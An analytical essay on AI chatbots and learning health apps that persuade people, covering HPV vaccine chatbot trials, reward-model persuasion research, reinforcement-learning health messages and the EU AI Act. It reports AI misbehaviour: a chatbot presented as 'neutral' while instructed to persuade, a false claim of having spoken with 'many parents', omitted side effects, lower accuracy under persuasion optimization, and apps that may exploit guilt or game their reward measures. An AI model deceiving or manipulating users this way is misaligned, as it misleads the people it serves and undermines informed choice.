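| Sehgal and colleagues | Official written material | No better in usual style, 5 points worse in conversational style |
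| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* | Unrelated chat | 9.7 points higher for sons, 7.7 for daughters |
| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* | CDC brochure | 1.7 points higher for sons, 2.2 for daughters, neither significant |

A newspaper could truthfully report the October trial under the headline "AI raises vaccine intentions by nearly ten points" or "AI no better than a brochure," depending on the comparison it chose. Comparing a chatbot with nothing measures the effect of the conversation together with the effect of being reminded that the vaccine exists. Comparing it with an unrelated chat rules out that people were merely responding to talking to an AI. Only the comparison with a brochure shows whether conversation adds anything to the information an agency already has. Scheffler, in *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*,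 quotes Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior researcher on Sehgal's trial, as saying that comparing a chatbot to nothing "isn't really a fair test."

Even a brochure can be a weak comparison. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of their trial, discusses a previous study in which GPT-4 Turbo beat a CDC brochure by about four points. Parents in that study had to spend only one minute with the brochure but spent twelve minutes on average with the chatbot.

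The October trial found no significant difference between the chatbot and the brochure, but calculating back from its published figures suggests the chatbot could plausibly have been anywhere from about one point worse to five points better. The chatbot also produced very large changes, of over 30 points, more often than the brochure did, though this came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

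Defenders of chatbots can fairly object that hardly anyone outside a paid study spends three minutes reading about HPV. If parents would open a chat but ignore a brochure, the chatbot would do more good even if the two were equally persuasive once read. Parents in Sehgal's trial did spend 70 seconds longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the written material. The Chinese parents, who could use the chatbot whenever they liked, typically logged in once, and a typical session lasted about three minutes. To settle the question, an agency could send half its parents a link to a chatbot and the other half a link to a good web page, with the same reminders, and count vaccinations in each group, which none of the three trials did.

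### What the developers asked for and what parents knew

Developers usually steer a chatbot with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Sehgal and colleagues published theirs, which gives the chatbot the goal "to very effectively persuade parents" to have their child vaccinated. They tell the chatbot to acknowledge a parent's concerns, correct mistakes with facts and persuade the parent of the vaccine's benefits. They don't tell it to mention the vaccine's harms or the limits of the evidence.

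The Chinese chatbot was closer to informing. Its developers built a database from Chinese health authorities' publications, had public health experts verify it, and set up the chatbot to answer from it. The database covered prices, types of vaccine, where to get a shot, and rebuttals of rumors. But the developers also designed the chatbot to increase vaccination. Similarly, the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes a planned chatbot that is meant both to raise confidence in the vaccine and to help parents "make informed choices." These goals conflict whenever being informed would make a parent less confident.

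Parents in Sehgal's trial knew they were talking to an AI. But before the chat, they read that its purpose was to see how humans and AI can engage around complicated topics, followed by "Remember that AI is neutral and nonjudgmental." The researchers may have meant only that the chatbot wouldn't look down on anyone. They also had a reason not to disclose the chatbot's goal, since parents who know what a study is for may give the answers they think the researchers want. Still, a parent who reads that an AI is neutral will not expect it to have instructions to persuade her.

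This is a clearer case of what Brown calls sneaky persuasion than any screening leaflet, because the screen explicitly described the AI as neutral, while a leaflet only suggests balance through its sober tone. In one sample conversation, the chatbot also told a parent it was there to provide the information she needed "to make the best choice for your child." It mentioned "many parents I've spoken with," although the software gave it only its instructions and the current conversation, so it had no record of talking to any other parent. This is a small falsehood, but people tell each other such things to gain trust, and someone checking claims about the vaccine would have no reason to flag it.

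Using the same screen with the public would be hard for an agency to defend. Leesa Lin, a researcher on the Chinese trial, told the German broadcaster DW that parents found that chatbot trustworthy, particularly when credible health institutions introduced it. An institution whose reputation leads parents to trust a chatbot should tell them the chatbot's purpose. It could say that the chatbot recommends the vaccine and will answer questions about it. None of the trials tested whether such a statement makes the chatbot less persuasive.

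### Accurate answers and balanced answers

The medical content was mostly accurate. In the October trial, a second AI model with access to web search checked all 15,559 of the chatbot's claims and found 0.4 percent (about 60) medically inaccurate. In Sehgal's trial, a clinician reviewed 50 replies and found them all accurate and clinically appropriate. Hou and colleagues vetted the database in advance and left the evaluation of the chatbot itself for a separate paper. *Evaluation of the feasibility of artificial intelligence models as patient information advisors* found that general-purpose chatbots could also give accurate and reliable information on HPV vaccination, though not in very readable language.

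But checking claims one at a time can't reveal omissions, so none of these checks measured balance. The chatbots in Sehgal's trial wrote roughly 3,000 replies, and the clinician's sample of 50 came only from those that another model had labeled as rich in evidence. A reply that dismissed a worry without offering evidence therefore had little chance of being included.

Sehgal and colleagues print two sample conversations in which a parent asked about side effects. The usual-style chatbot listed pain, mild fever, headache, nausea and dizziness, and suggested having the daughter sit or lie down after the shot in case she fainted. The conversational chatbot, limited to three sentences, mentioned pain, headache and low fever and said that these were much less concerning than cancer. When that parent later asked directly what safety concerns put other parents off, the chatbot replied that some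 worry about allergic reactions or believe myths about long-term illness. It never mentioned fainting or said how common allergic reactions are.

Everything the conversational chatbot told this parent about side effects may have been true. A short answer is easier to take in, and the parent could have asked for more. But neither chatbot said how much the vaccine would lower a child's chance of cancer. Brown and de Barra found the same omission on the NHS's cervical screening page. Two conversations out of 449 can't show how often the chatbots left this out, but a clinician could get a fair idea by reading fifty whole conversations.

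### Training a model on what worked

A model told to be persuasive relies on whatever it has already learned. A developer could instead train the model on records of which conversations changed people's minds, which would make each reply an effect-optimized message. None of the three HPV trials did this, and the best evidence on such training concerns politics.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 LLMs about political issues such as housing or immigration. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used the results to train models in two ways.

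They first had models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised persuasion by 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. For the second method, they built a reward model, a separate model that learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and used the one the reward model rated most persuasive. In effect, this pretested replies on a simulated audience during the conversation, much as Han's digital twins stood in for smokers.

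The second method worked, raising the persuasive effect of freely available models by 2.3 points on average. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

Choosing replies this way also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitating good conversations had raised that share by 4.9 points, so training on persuasive examples doesn't have to make a model less truthful. But instructions alone can also reduce accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were 27 percent more persuasive when told to emphasize facts and evidence than when told only to be as persuasive as possible. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to emphasize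 facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, predicted persuasion. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones. An agency could therefore probably remove the false claims without making its chatbot much less persuasive. But if it judged the chatbot only by how many minds it changed, it would have no reason to, because leaving them in would not lower the score.

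The reward model is a very clear example of what worries Klenk. It was trained to predict how far a reply would move people, and nothing in its training rewarded giving them a reason. But the replies it selected contained slightly more factual claims than the chatbot's ordinary replies. Those extra claims don't help defend the chatbot against the charge of manipulation on Klenk's account, because it is in the same position as Gorin's vote-seeking politician, but they do on Noggle's, as long as they are true and leave people with an accurate picture.

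Agencies that never train a chatbot to persuade can still be affected by someone else's training. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released about seven months apart. The later one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. A health department that updated its model and kept the same instructions could get a similar change without choosing it.

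### How LLMs compare with people

Researchers disagreed for some time about whether LLMs are more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found essentially no difference. The standardized difference was 0.02 in the LLMs' favor, and even 0.2 is considered small.

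That average combines studies of long conversations with studies of a single short message, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The results varied far more than chance would explain. The one study of vaccination messages measured perceived effectiveness, which O'Keefe found to be a weak guide to persuasion. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average describes models that are now old.

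*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about British policy. The AI beat champion debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9, although the debaters had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. It also raised far more for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity. The researchers had instructed these models to persuade but had not trained them on persuasive success, so models can now be this persuasive with instructions alone.

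The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to writing replies at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

This helps explain why a chatbot can beat a champion debater but only tie with a leaflet. A debater has to type each point while the other person waits, but the official HPV material gave parents about 600 edited words at once. In the 2025 political experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message, but that message was only 200 words long. The HPV chatbot that used its usual style also wrote more than twice as much as the conversational one and did somewhat better. But the HPV trials used older models in shorter conversations, and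 a current model might well beat the leaflet.

### How much of this applies to vaccines

The loss of accuracy is probably smaller for the HPV vaccine than for politics. Decades of research support the vaccine, whereas a model arguing one side of a housing dispute may run short of solid facts. Claims in the October trial averaged 95 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 77 in the 2025 political conversations. Different models checked the two sets of claims, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. It might be smaller for other health subjects. LSHTM's *New AI chatbot parents improves HPV vaccine uptake* reports that the Chinese team is adapting its chatbot for topics including mental health, where the right advice is often less clear.

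The tendency to leave things out probably applies to vaccines as much as to politics. If mentioning fainting makes parents hesitate, a reward model trained on vaccination intentions will learn to give higher scores to messages that omit it, much as an agency that picks leaflets by uptake would favor leaflets that omit it. Nobody has shown this happening with vaccines, but it follows from what the reward model is trained to do.

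Parents are unlikely to notice many of a chatbot's false claims. In the 2026 experiments, how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy these systems. Parents may be more careful about their children's health than about housing policy, but most can't check a claim about vaccine trials during a three-minute chat.

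The AI's effect on people's political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. This matters less for a vaccine, because a child who has had the shots stays vaccinated after the parent forgets the argument. But the fading gives an agency a reason to have its chatbot push for a booking while the parent is still persuaded, and some parents would have declined if they had waited a week.

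### Answering a parent's own doubt

The best argument for these chatbots is that parents can ask them questions. The Chinese parents asked 16,950, and almost nine in ten of those who used the chatbot asked about safety or side effects. They also asked about cost, eligibility and the different types of vaccine. The chatbot group's average score on a ten-question test about HPV rose from 6.3 to 7.1, while the other group's hardly changed, and the chatbot group also got better at recognizing rumors. A mother who asks whether her fifteen-year-old is too old for the vaccine, and gets a correct answer, has a better reason to act than someone moved by a picture of a kitten.

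So far, little evidence supports the fear that chatbots will find each person's psychological weak spot. In the 2025 political experiments, giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. The HPV chatbots used personal information modestly. The one in Sehgal's trial received the parent's biggest worry from an earlier survey and raised it as a concern some parents have. That is a sensible place to start, and parents had been told on screen that the chat would cover topics from their earlier answers.

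Tone may matter more. Chinese parents could talk to an "expert" chatbot that gave detailed answers with references or to a warmer "nurse" chatbot. Both used the same database, but 9.6 percent of the parents who tried the nurse booked or got a vaccination, compared with 5.2 percent of those who used only the expert. Parents chose which chatbot to use, so those who picked the nurse may already have been more willing to vaccinate. If the nurse did cause the difference, an agency that chooses between chatbots by counting bookings will keep the nurse and drop the expert, along with the references that let parents check the answers.

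A chatbot also has more control than a leaflet over which doubts get attention. It can answer an easy worry at length and a hard one in half a sentence, then ask whether the parent feels more comfortable, as one of the sample chatbots did. A parent who has told the chatbot exactly what she wants to know has more reason than a leaflet's reader to assume that nothing important is missing, so an answer that omits a risk the chatbot could have described is more misleading than a leaflet that never mentioned the subject.

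Developers could address much of this by instructing the chatbot to answer any question about harms first, with rates where they exist, to say when the evidence is uncertain, and only then to recommend the vaccine. Brown would not object to the recommendation. These instructions might persuade fewer parents than the ones Sehgal's team used, but the vaccine's benefits are so large that most parents who get full answers should still have good reason to accept it.

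## Health apps that learn which message makes each user act

A phone app can send someone messages every day for months and use a step counter or an electronic pill bottle to record what the person does next. It can therefore run a small experiment on each user and keep adjusting its messages based on the results.

The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score, called the reward. At each decision point, the app checks the user's situation, such as the time of day and recent activity, and either sends a message or stays silent. It then records whether the user acts and updates its estimate of what works for this person in this situation. It also has to keep trying messages that have worked less well so far, because one of them may turn out to be better.

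The walking app HeartSteps is a well-documented example. In its first study, 37 sedentary adults used it for 42 days. Five times a day, the app decided at random, with a 30 percent chance, whether to suggest an activity suited to the moment. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) used the results to design a learning version of the app for a 90-day trial with people who had mildly high blood pressure. Users picked the five times, and the app learned from how many steps they took in the 30 minutes after each one.

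In the first study, suggestions became less effective the longer people took part, so Liao's team had the new version keep a running count of recent suggestions, which they call the dosage. At each decision point, the app multiplies the count by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the previous decision point. A suggestion therefore loses half its weight in just under three days. The app uses the count to estimate how much another suggestion now would reduce later walking, and weighs that against the estimated gain in steps from sending it.

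Researchers have since built similar systems for other habits, including toothbrushing and cannabis use, as *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes.

### Two messages and 400 sends

HeartSteps uses a method called Thompson sampling, which chooses each message with a probability equal to the current estimated chance that it is the best one. Suppose an app has sent two messages about walking 200 times each. One makes users feel guilty for letting their families down, and the other gives a fact about blood sugar. Users went for a walk after 24 of the guilt messages and 20 of the factual ones.

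If the app started with no prior view, its best estimates of the two success rates are now 12.4 and 10.4 percent, with a good deal of uncertainty around both. Before each send, it draws a random value from the plausible range for each message and sends whichever message got the higher value. The estimates differ by 2.0 points, and the uncertainty in that difference (its standard deviation) is about 3.15 points. So

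chance that the guilt message gets the higher value ≈ P(Z < 2.0 / 3.15) ≈ 0.74,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The app now sends the guilt message about 74 percent of the time.

The evidence for this is weak. If the two messages worked equally well, a gap of four or more walks would appear more than half the time. Thompson sampling allows for this uncertainty by continuing to send the factual message, so if the guilt message is worse, later results will tend to correct the app. But correction is slow when the app learns from one person. At five messages a day, 400 sends take 80 days, nearly the whole of the HeartSteps trial.

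As with the flu texts, more data would show which message works but not why. If the app sent ten times as many messages and the success rates stayed the same, it would choose the guilt message about 98 percent of the time, but it would still have no record of whether users had remembered a good reason to walk or felt ashamed.

### Pills, steps and moods

Three trials have tested how well this kind of learning works. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports on REINFORCE, a six-month trial that texted people with diabetes about their pills. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) describes DIAMANTE, a 24-week walking program for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. *Personalizing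 a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) evaluates StayWell, a 60-day program that texted people tips for coping with stress and low mood.

| | REINFORCE | DIAMANTE | StayWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 60 | 168 | 1,121 |
| Reward | Doses logged by a pill bottle | Daily steps logged by a phone | Daily mood rating, 1 to 9 |
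| Result with learned messages | 74.3% of doses taken | Steps up 19% | Depression score down 27% |
| Result with random messages | Not tested | Steps up 1.6% | Depression score down 23% |
| Result without these messages | 67.7% of doses taken | Steps up 3.9% | Depression score down 24% |

In REINFORCE, software chose each day's text from a pool of 128 that the researchers had written. It learned which features to include, such as a mention of loved ones or a warning about the harm of skipping pills. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Lauffenburger and colleagues estimated that adherence rose by 13.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 27.1. The comparison group got no daily texts, so the trial can't show whether the learning helped or whether any daily text would have worked as well.

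The software often sent warnings at first and later shifted toward texts about the benefits of taking the pills, which the researchers see as a sign that it was learning. Yet patients took 81 percent of their doses on days with a warning and 76 percent on days with a positive message. These averages don't establish which kind of text worked better, because the software chose who got which text and when. But they show how hard it can be, even for the people running a trial, to tell whether the software's shift was justified.

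In the DIAMANTE trial, the group with learned messages increased its daily steps more than the group with random messages, but it also started lowest. In the researchers' statistical model, it rose from 3,197 steps a day to 3,803, while the random group went from 3,698 to 3,757. The two groups ended within 50 steps of each other, so some of the gain may have been catching up. The learning software also skipped the motivational message only 9 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the random group, so its users may have walked more because they got more messages.

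In StayWell, the largest of the three, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The software learned separately for each person, choosing among six kinds of tip or none and three times of day. In 60 days it could try each of those 21 combinations fewer than three times on average. There may also have been little to learn. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, examined the people who got random tips and found that, on average, no kind of tip raised mood by more than 0.06 points on the nine-point scale. There are still two reasons for another trial. Some tips seemed to help people in poorer health when the tips arrived in the morning, and in a later analysis of the main trial, people with mild depression did better with learned messages than with random ones.

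Learning software can also fail without anyone noticing. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues had to drop 97 people because a coding error kept them from getting the learned messages. In an earlier trial, *A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety*, another coding error gave everyone random messages. People in that trial improved anyway, so without a check, the researchers could have credited the improvement to software that had learned nothing. Even when the code works, apparent personalization can be due to chance, and *Did we personalize?* (2023) proposes testing for this by resampling the data.

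### Prompts that an LLM writes

In these trials, people wrote the messages and software chose among them. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested messages written by an LLM. Each day for four weeks, 54 people reported how confident they felt about exercising, wrote a few lines about their day, and then received one message, which they rated from 1 to 5 for how acceptable they found it. Some messages were fixed templates, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the others to fit what the person had reported.

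The LLM's messages averaged about 3.8, and the templates about 2.7. The templates were much shorter, so people may simply have liked getting a fuller reply. The learning software had no detectable benefit, since the templates it picked scored about the same as random ones.

High ratings may not have made anyone keener to exercise. Only 28 people completed matching surveys before and after the study. They reported feeling less guilty about not exercising but agreed more strongly that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, and the second survey fell during final exams.

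Other evidence on LLM-written prompts also concerns which messages people prefer. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 68 percent of 632 people preferred an LLM's messages to those of human experts. A small trial by Tundra Space, *Enhancing Physical Activity With LLM-Generated Coaching Prompts*, will measure physical activity instead. It lists 50 participants, two weeks of texts, and a completion date of December 1, 2026.

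So it is still uncertain whether apps that learn which message to send make people healthier than apps that send decent messages at random. The ethical questions don't depend on the answer, because an app can steer someone by a method they would object to even if the method barely works.

### An audience of one

Someone who installs a walking app usually wants to walk more, whereas the young men California aimed "Gala Event" at hadn't asked for help with their smoking. The user's own wish to change removes much of the worry about paternalism. Users can also leave, as people in DIAMANTE could by replying "STOP" to the messages.

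But an app's messages get much less scrutiny than a television campaign. Critics could argue about "Gala Event" because everyone saw the same advertisement. If an app sends one woman mostly guilt messages and her neighbor mostly facts, neither knows that the other's messages are different. Nobody at the company chose either mix, and there is no final version to approve because the mixes keep changing. Someone could review every message in the pool and still miss the problem, because a single text mentioning a user's children may be a fair reminder, but sixty in a row would be hard to defend.

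An app that learns which messages work on each user could also send more guilt messages to people who already feel guilty too easily, because they may respond to them most. On Noggle's account of manipulation, the app would then be exploiting an emotion that is out of proportion. None of the three trials tested for this. In REINFORCE, an exploratory analysis suggested that 16 of the 29 patients responded about equally to every kind of message, so the opportunity for such targeting may be limited.

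### What agreeing to a goal covers

Suppose a man asks his brother to help him stop drinking. His request covers reminders, and probably some nagging, but not a made-up story about their mother crying over him, even though the story serves the goal he chose. A person who agrees to a goal permits the means he would expect, and others need to ask him before using any others.

Users of a walking app would expect reminders, encouragement and facts about exercise. Most would probably not expect the app to test whether shame works better on them. Some might agree to this if asked, just as some people pay a trainer to shout at them, knowing that the shouting is meant to make them work harder. A user can give the app the same kind of permission only if she knows that it tries different kinds of pressure and keeps the ones that work.

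Participants in these trials gave informed consent, and Aguilera and colleagues told theirs what kind of app it was and how often it would send messages. A television campaign can't do as much. But nobody knows at the start which tactic the app will use most with a given user three months later, so users can't be told this when they consent.

The goal can change too, as it has in HeartSteps. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the earlier version aimed at more steps, but newer evidence suggests that people keep exercising if they feel good about it. The next version will therefore aim to improve those feelings, partly by pairing suggestions to walk with something pleasant. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, called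 ADAPT, which was due to start in fall 2026 with 75 people. Over 36 weeks, the software will decide 12 times a week whether to send a suggestion. Its reward will be an estimate of how people feel about being active, based mainly on a weekly questionnaire.

This is probably a better goal than steps, but a more intimate one. A person who agreed to reminders about walking hasn't necessarily agreed to let an app change what she enjoys. Raz's account of manipulation covers influence that distorts how people form their preferences. If the app gets her to try a quiet route by the river and she likes it, it hasn't distorted anything. The case is less clear if she comes to like walking because the app kept pairing it with cheerful pictures. ADAPT's researchers can explain the new goal to people before they join, but a commercial app could make the same change in an overnight update. It should ask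 its users for consent again, especially if the new goal benefits the company, as time spent in the app does.

### When the score rises and life doesn't improve

A learning app pursues whatever its designers can measure, and each of these measures can go up without the user being better off.

HeartSteps receives its full reward when its suggestion leads a user to take her two o'clock walk at one o'clock, even if she walks no farther that day. DIAMANTE avoided this problem by counting steps for the whole day. However, it used people's phones to count them and gave no instructions about carrying the phones, so someone who started keeping the phone in a pocket would have seemed to walk more. The trial enrolled people with symptoms of depression, but its main report covers only their steps.

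Doses are a better measure, since doctors prescribe pills to treat a condition. Yet REINFORCE produced no detectable gain among patients whose blood sugar was furthest above target. Lauffenburger and colleagues suggest that these patients may need stronger treatment as well as better adherence. For them, a perfect record could make a prescription that isn't working look effective. Other patients skip pills because of side effects and need to talk to a doctor, but the software would respond to every skipped dose by trying a different text.

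Mood ratings seem closest to wellbeing, but StayWell shows how software could raise them without improving anyone's mood. The program asked about mood three hours after each tip, so the software's choice of when to send the tip also determined when people were asked. Figueroa and colleagues found that ratings were 0.086 points higher when the message went out between 3 and 6 pm, a larger difference than any kind of tip made on average. Software could therefore earn a higher reward just by asking later in the day, though it isn't known whether StayWell's did. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues sensibly judged the program by separate depression and anxiety questionnaires, whose scores the software wasn't trying to improve. If they had relied on the mood ratings, they might have mistaken an effect of timing for an improvement in health.

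Use of an app is the weakest measure of the four. *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood* describes a pilot in which learned messages encouraged people to continue with an online program. That is reasonable if the program helps them. But in StayWell, the people who got no tips answered the mood question most often, 81 percent of the time compared with 74 percent for those who got learned messages. A company that judged StayWell by replies would have concluded that the tips did harm, even though depression improved by about as much in both groups.

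### Limits on the software and what they cost

The simplest limit is to let the app choose only from messages that people have approved in advance, as in REINFORCE, DIAMANTE and StayWell. Patients helped shape DIAMANTE's messages, as parents did for the Australian vaccine reminders. If every approved message gives users a good reason to act, this limit also partly answers Klenk.

Such a pool rules out messages that an LLM writes on the spot. This may make the app less appealing, since Song's participants rated the templates about a point lower than the LLM's messages, but nobody has shown that it makes people exercise less. A looser limit is to let the LLM write its own messages, but only of an approved type. Song and colleagues tried this by having the learning software pick one of four types before the LLM wrote the text. These messages scored 3.79, the same as when the LLM chose the type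 itself. But approving a type doesn't guarantee that each message is true or fair.

A designer can also exclude certain tactics. In Song's study, messages about the downsides of inactivity were the least popular, averaging 2.93 compared with 3.74 for messages about the benefits of exercise, so dropping them would probably please users. There is less evidence about how excluding tactics affects behavior. *Incorporating Behavioral Science in Medication Adherence Communication* reports a trial of six versions of a letter about blood pressure pills, some of which used techniques such as telling people what others do. Patients had enough pills for 81 percent of days in every group, including the one that got no letter. Since none of the letters made a difference, with or without the techniques, the trial can't show how much a ban would weaken a program that works.

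ADAPT will keep the chance of sending a suggestion between 10 and 90 percent, however strongly the data favor sending or withholding one. The software will therefore sometimes make the less favored choice, but this randomness lets researchers check later whether the suggestions helped.

Users can also have some control. HeartSteps let them set the times for suggestions, and ADAPT will let them switch suggestions off for a while. In *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025), users describe how they are doing in their own words, and an LLM filters the learning software's suggestions to fit. None of these trials told some users how the software chooses and compared them with the rest to see whether disclosure makes the messages less effective.

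An app could go further and show users what it has learned about them. It might tell a woman that she seems slightly more likely to walk after a message about letting her family down, that the evidence is weak, and that she can turn such messages off. This would be an endorsement test with one person, who is also the only person the messages affect. If the success rates in the two-message example are right, she would take about three fewer walks in every 200 prompts after turning off the guilt messages.

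## Rules for AI that influences users for their own good

The researchers who limited what their health apps could send were mostly following their own judgment. The European Union has a law, the AI Act of 2024, that bans some manipulative AI systems. The central issue in the American rulings on cigarette packs was companies' free speech, whereas this ban is meant to protect the people a system influences.

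The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the ban. One example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people toward a healthier life and get them to quit bad habits such as smoking. The Commission concludes that the ban doesn't apply to this chatbot.

### Why the stop-smoking chatbot is allowed

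Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans a system only if it meets four conditions at once.

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
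4. The distorted behavior causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The chatbot clearly meets condition 1, and by the European Commission's description it also meets condition 2. Subliminal techniques include pictures shown too briefly to notice consciously and words masked by other sounds. The Commission thinks these techniques get past people's rational defenses.

The chatbot probably meets condition 3 as well. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing, among other things, how the AI system might affect one's behavior. A smoker who is unaware of the chatbot's hidden messages doesn't know this. If the messages work, she also quits when she otherwise wouldn't have.

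The remaining condition for the ban is significant harm. The Commission accepts that giving up cigarettes may cause discomfort and stress, but calls this temporary, unavoidable and "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health." It lists the chatbot among manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to do significant harm. The chatbot falls outside the ban because quitting smoking is good for people, and the Commission never claims that the technique is acceptable.

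The main kinds of harm that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic, so secretly influencing someone doesn't count as a harm in itself. This is odd, because the Commission gives protecting individual autonomy as a reason for the ban. If the chatbot steers a smoker without her knowledge, she loses some autonomy even if her health improves.

One practical argument for requiring harm is that the penalty is severe. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says that such a severe ban should have a narrow scope. Milder laws can cover other cases. European consumer law, for instance, prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm. But that law protects consumers from businesses, so a free chatbot run by a health ministry might be covered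 by neither the ban nor consumer law.

### What good intentions and true statements count for

Several of the Commission's other examples also involve systems that are supposed to help the people they influence.

| System | What it does | The Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-smoking chatbot | Steers users with subliminal techniques | Not banned, because significant harm is unlikely |
| Wellbeing chatbot | Exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise dangerously | Banned, even if its maker meant well |
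| Language course | Uses subliminal techniques openly, with users' consent | Not manipulative |
| Psychological treatment | Uses subliminal techniques with the patient's explicit consent | Not banned if it follows the law and medical standards |
| Security training | Tricks staff with imitation scam messages | Not banned, because it is temporary, useful and does no significant harm |

The maker of the wellbeing chatbot wants users to lead healthy lives, but the chatbot pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water, and one of them could have a heart attack. Despite the maker's good intentions, the Commission would ban the chatbot if such harm was reasonably likely and the maker hadn't taken proper steps to prevent it.

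This example also helps clarify whose benefits can outweigh whose harms, which the stop-smoking case leaves open. Suppose hidden messages save 20 of every 1,000 smokers from an early death and push two others into severe depression. The net effect is clearly good. But in the wellbeing case the Commission doesn't ask how many users got fitter, and the Act covers significant harm to a single person. So a stop-smoking chatbot likely to make even a few users seriously depressed could fall under the ban, however many lives it saved. The smoker's discomfort is different because the person who feels it also benefits.

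Accurate content doesn't exempt a system from the ban either. The Commission suggests using consumer law to interpret the ban, and the EU's Court of Justice has held under that law that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. For example, an HPV chatbot might leave out fainting whenever a parent asks about side effects. Even if all its statements were true, it could meet condition 2, because the Commission counts misleading information as a deceptive technique. It would probably still fall outside the ban, since the vaccine is very unlikely to harm the child.

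### A hidden influence in favor of healthy habits

The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion. Someone who persuades may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but is open about it. An AI system that persuades comes with an explanation of its objectives and how it works, gives people relevant and accurate information, and helps them judge it for themselves. A chatbot that relies on messages its users can't perceive does none of these things.

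The Commission seems aware of the difficulty, because it adds that there are "no hidden attempts to influence decision-making beyond promoting healthy habits." But in saying so it concedes that there is a hidden attempt to promote healthy habits, which is manipulation by its own account of persuasion.

A more charitable reading is that users of the therapeutic chatbot know what it is for. The word "beyond" would then rule out a second purpose that they don't know about, such as selling them the maker's own nicotine gum. That would be a useful limit. But as with the walking apps, agreeing to a goal doesn't mean agreeing to every method. If users had also agreed to the subliminal messages, the Commission could have cleared the chatbot for the same reason as the language course, without discussing harm.

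The language course is much easier to defend. The company tells people that it uses subliminal techniques, and they can decide whether to take the course. Calling this persuasion, as the Commission does, is a stretch, because a picture that flashes by too quickly to see isn't an argument, even if people are told about it. It is more like hypnosis, which works on people who have asked for it. But allowing the course seems right. A stop-smoking company could also disclose its techniques and let people choose, and it is hard to see why the Commission didn't require that.

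### Techniques that nobody chose

The ban can also cover a system that learns to manipulate people without being designed to. The European Commission mentions that an AI system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn deceptive ones because they improve its performance. So if a stop-smoking app learns to shame some of its users, the company can't defend itself by saying that nobody there planned it. The company has a better defense if the manipulation was incidental and it took proper precautions.

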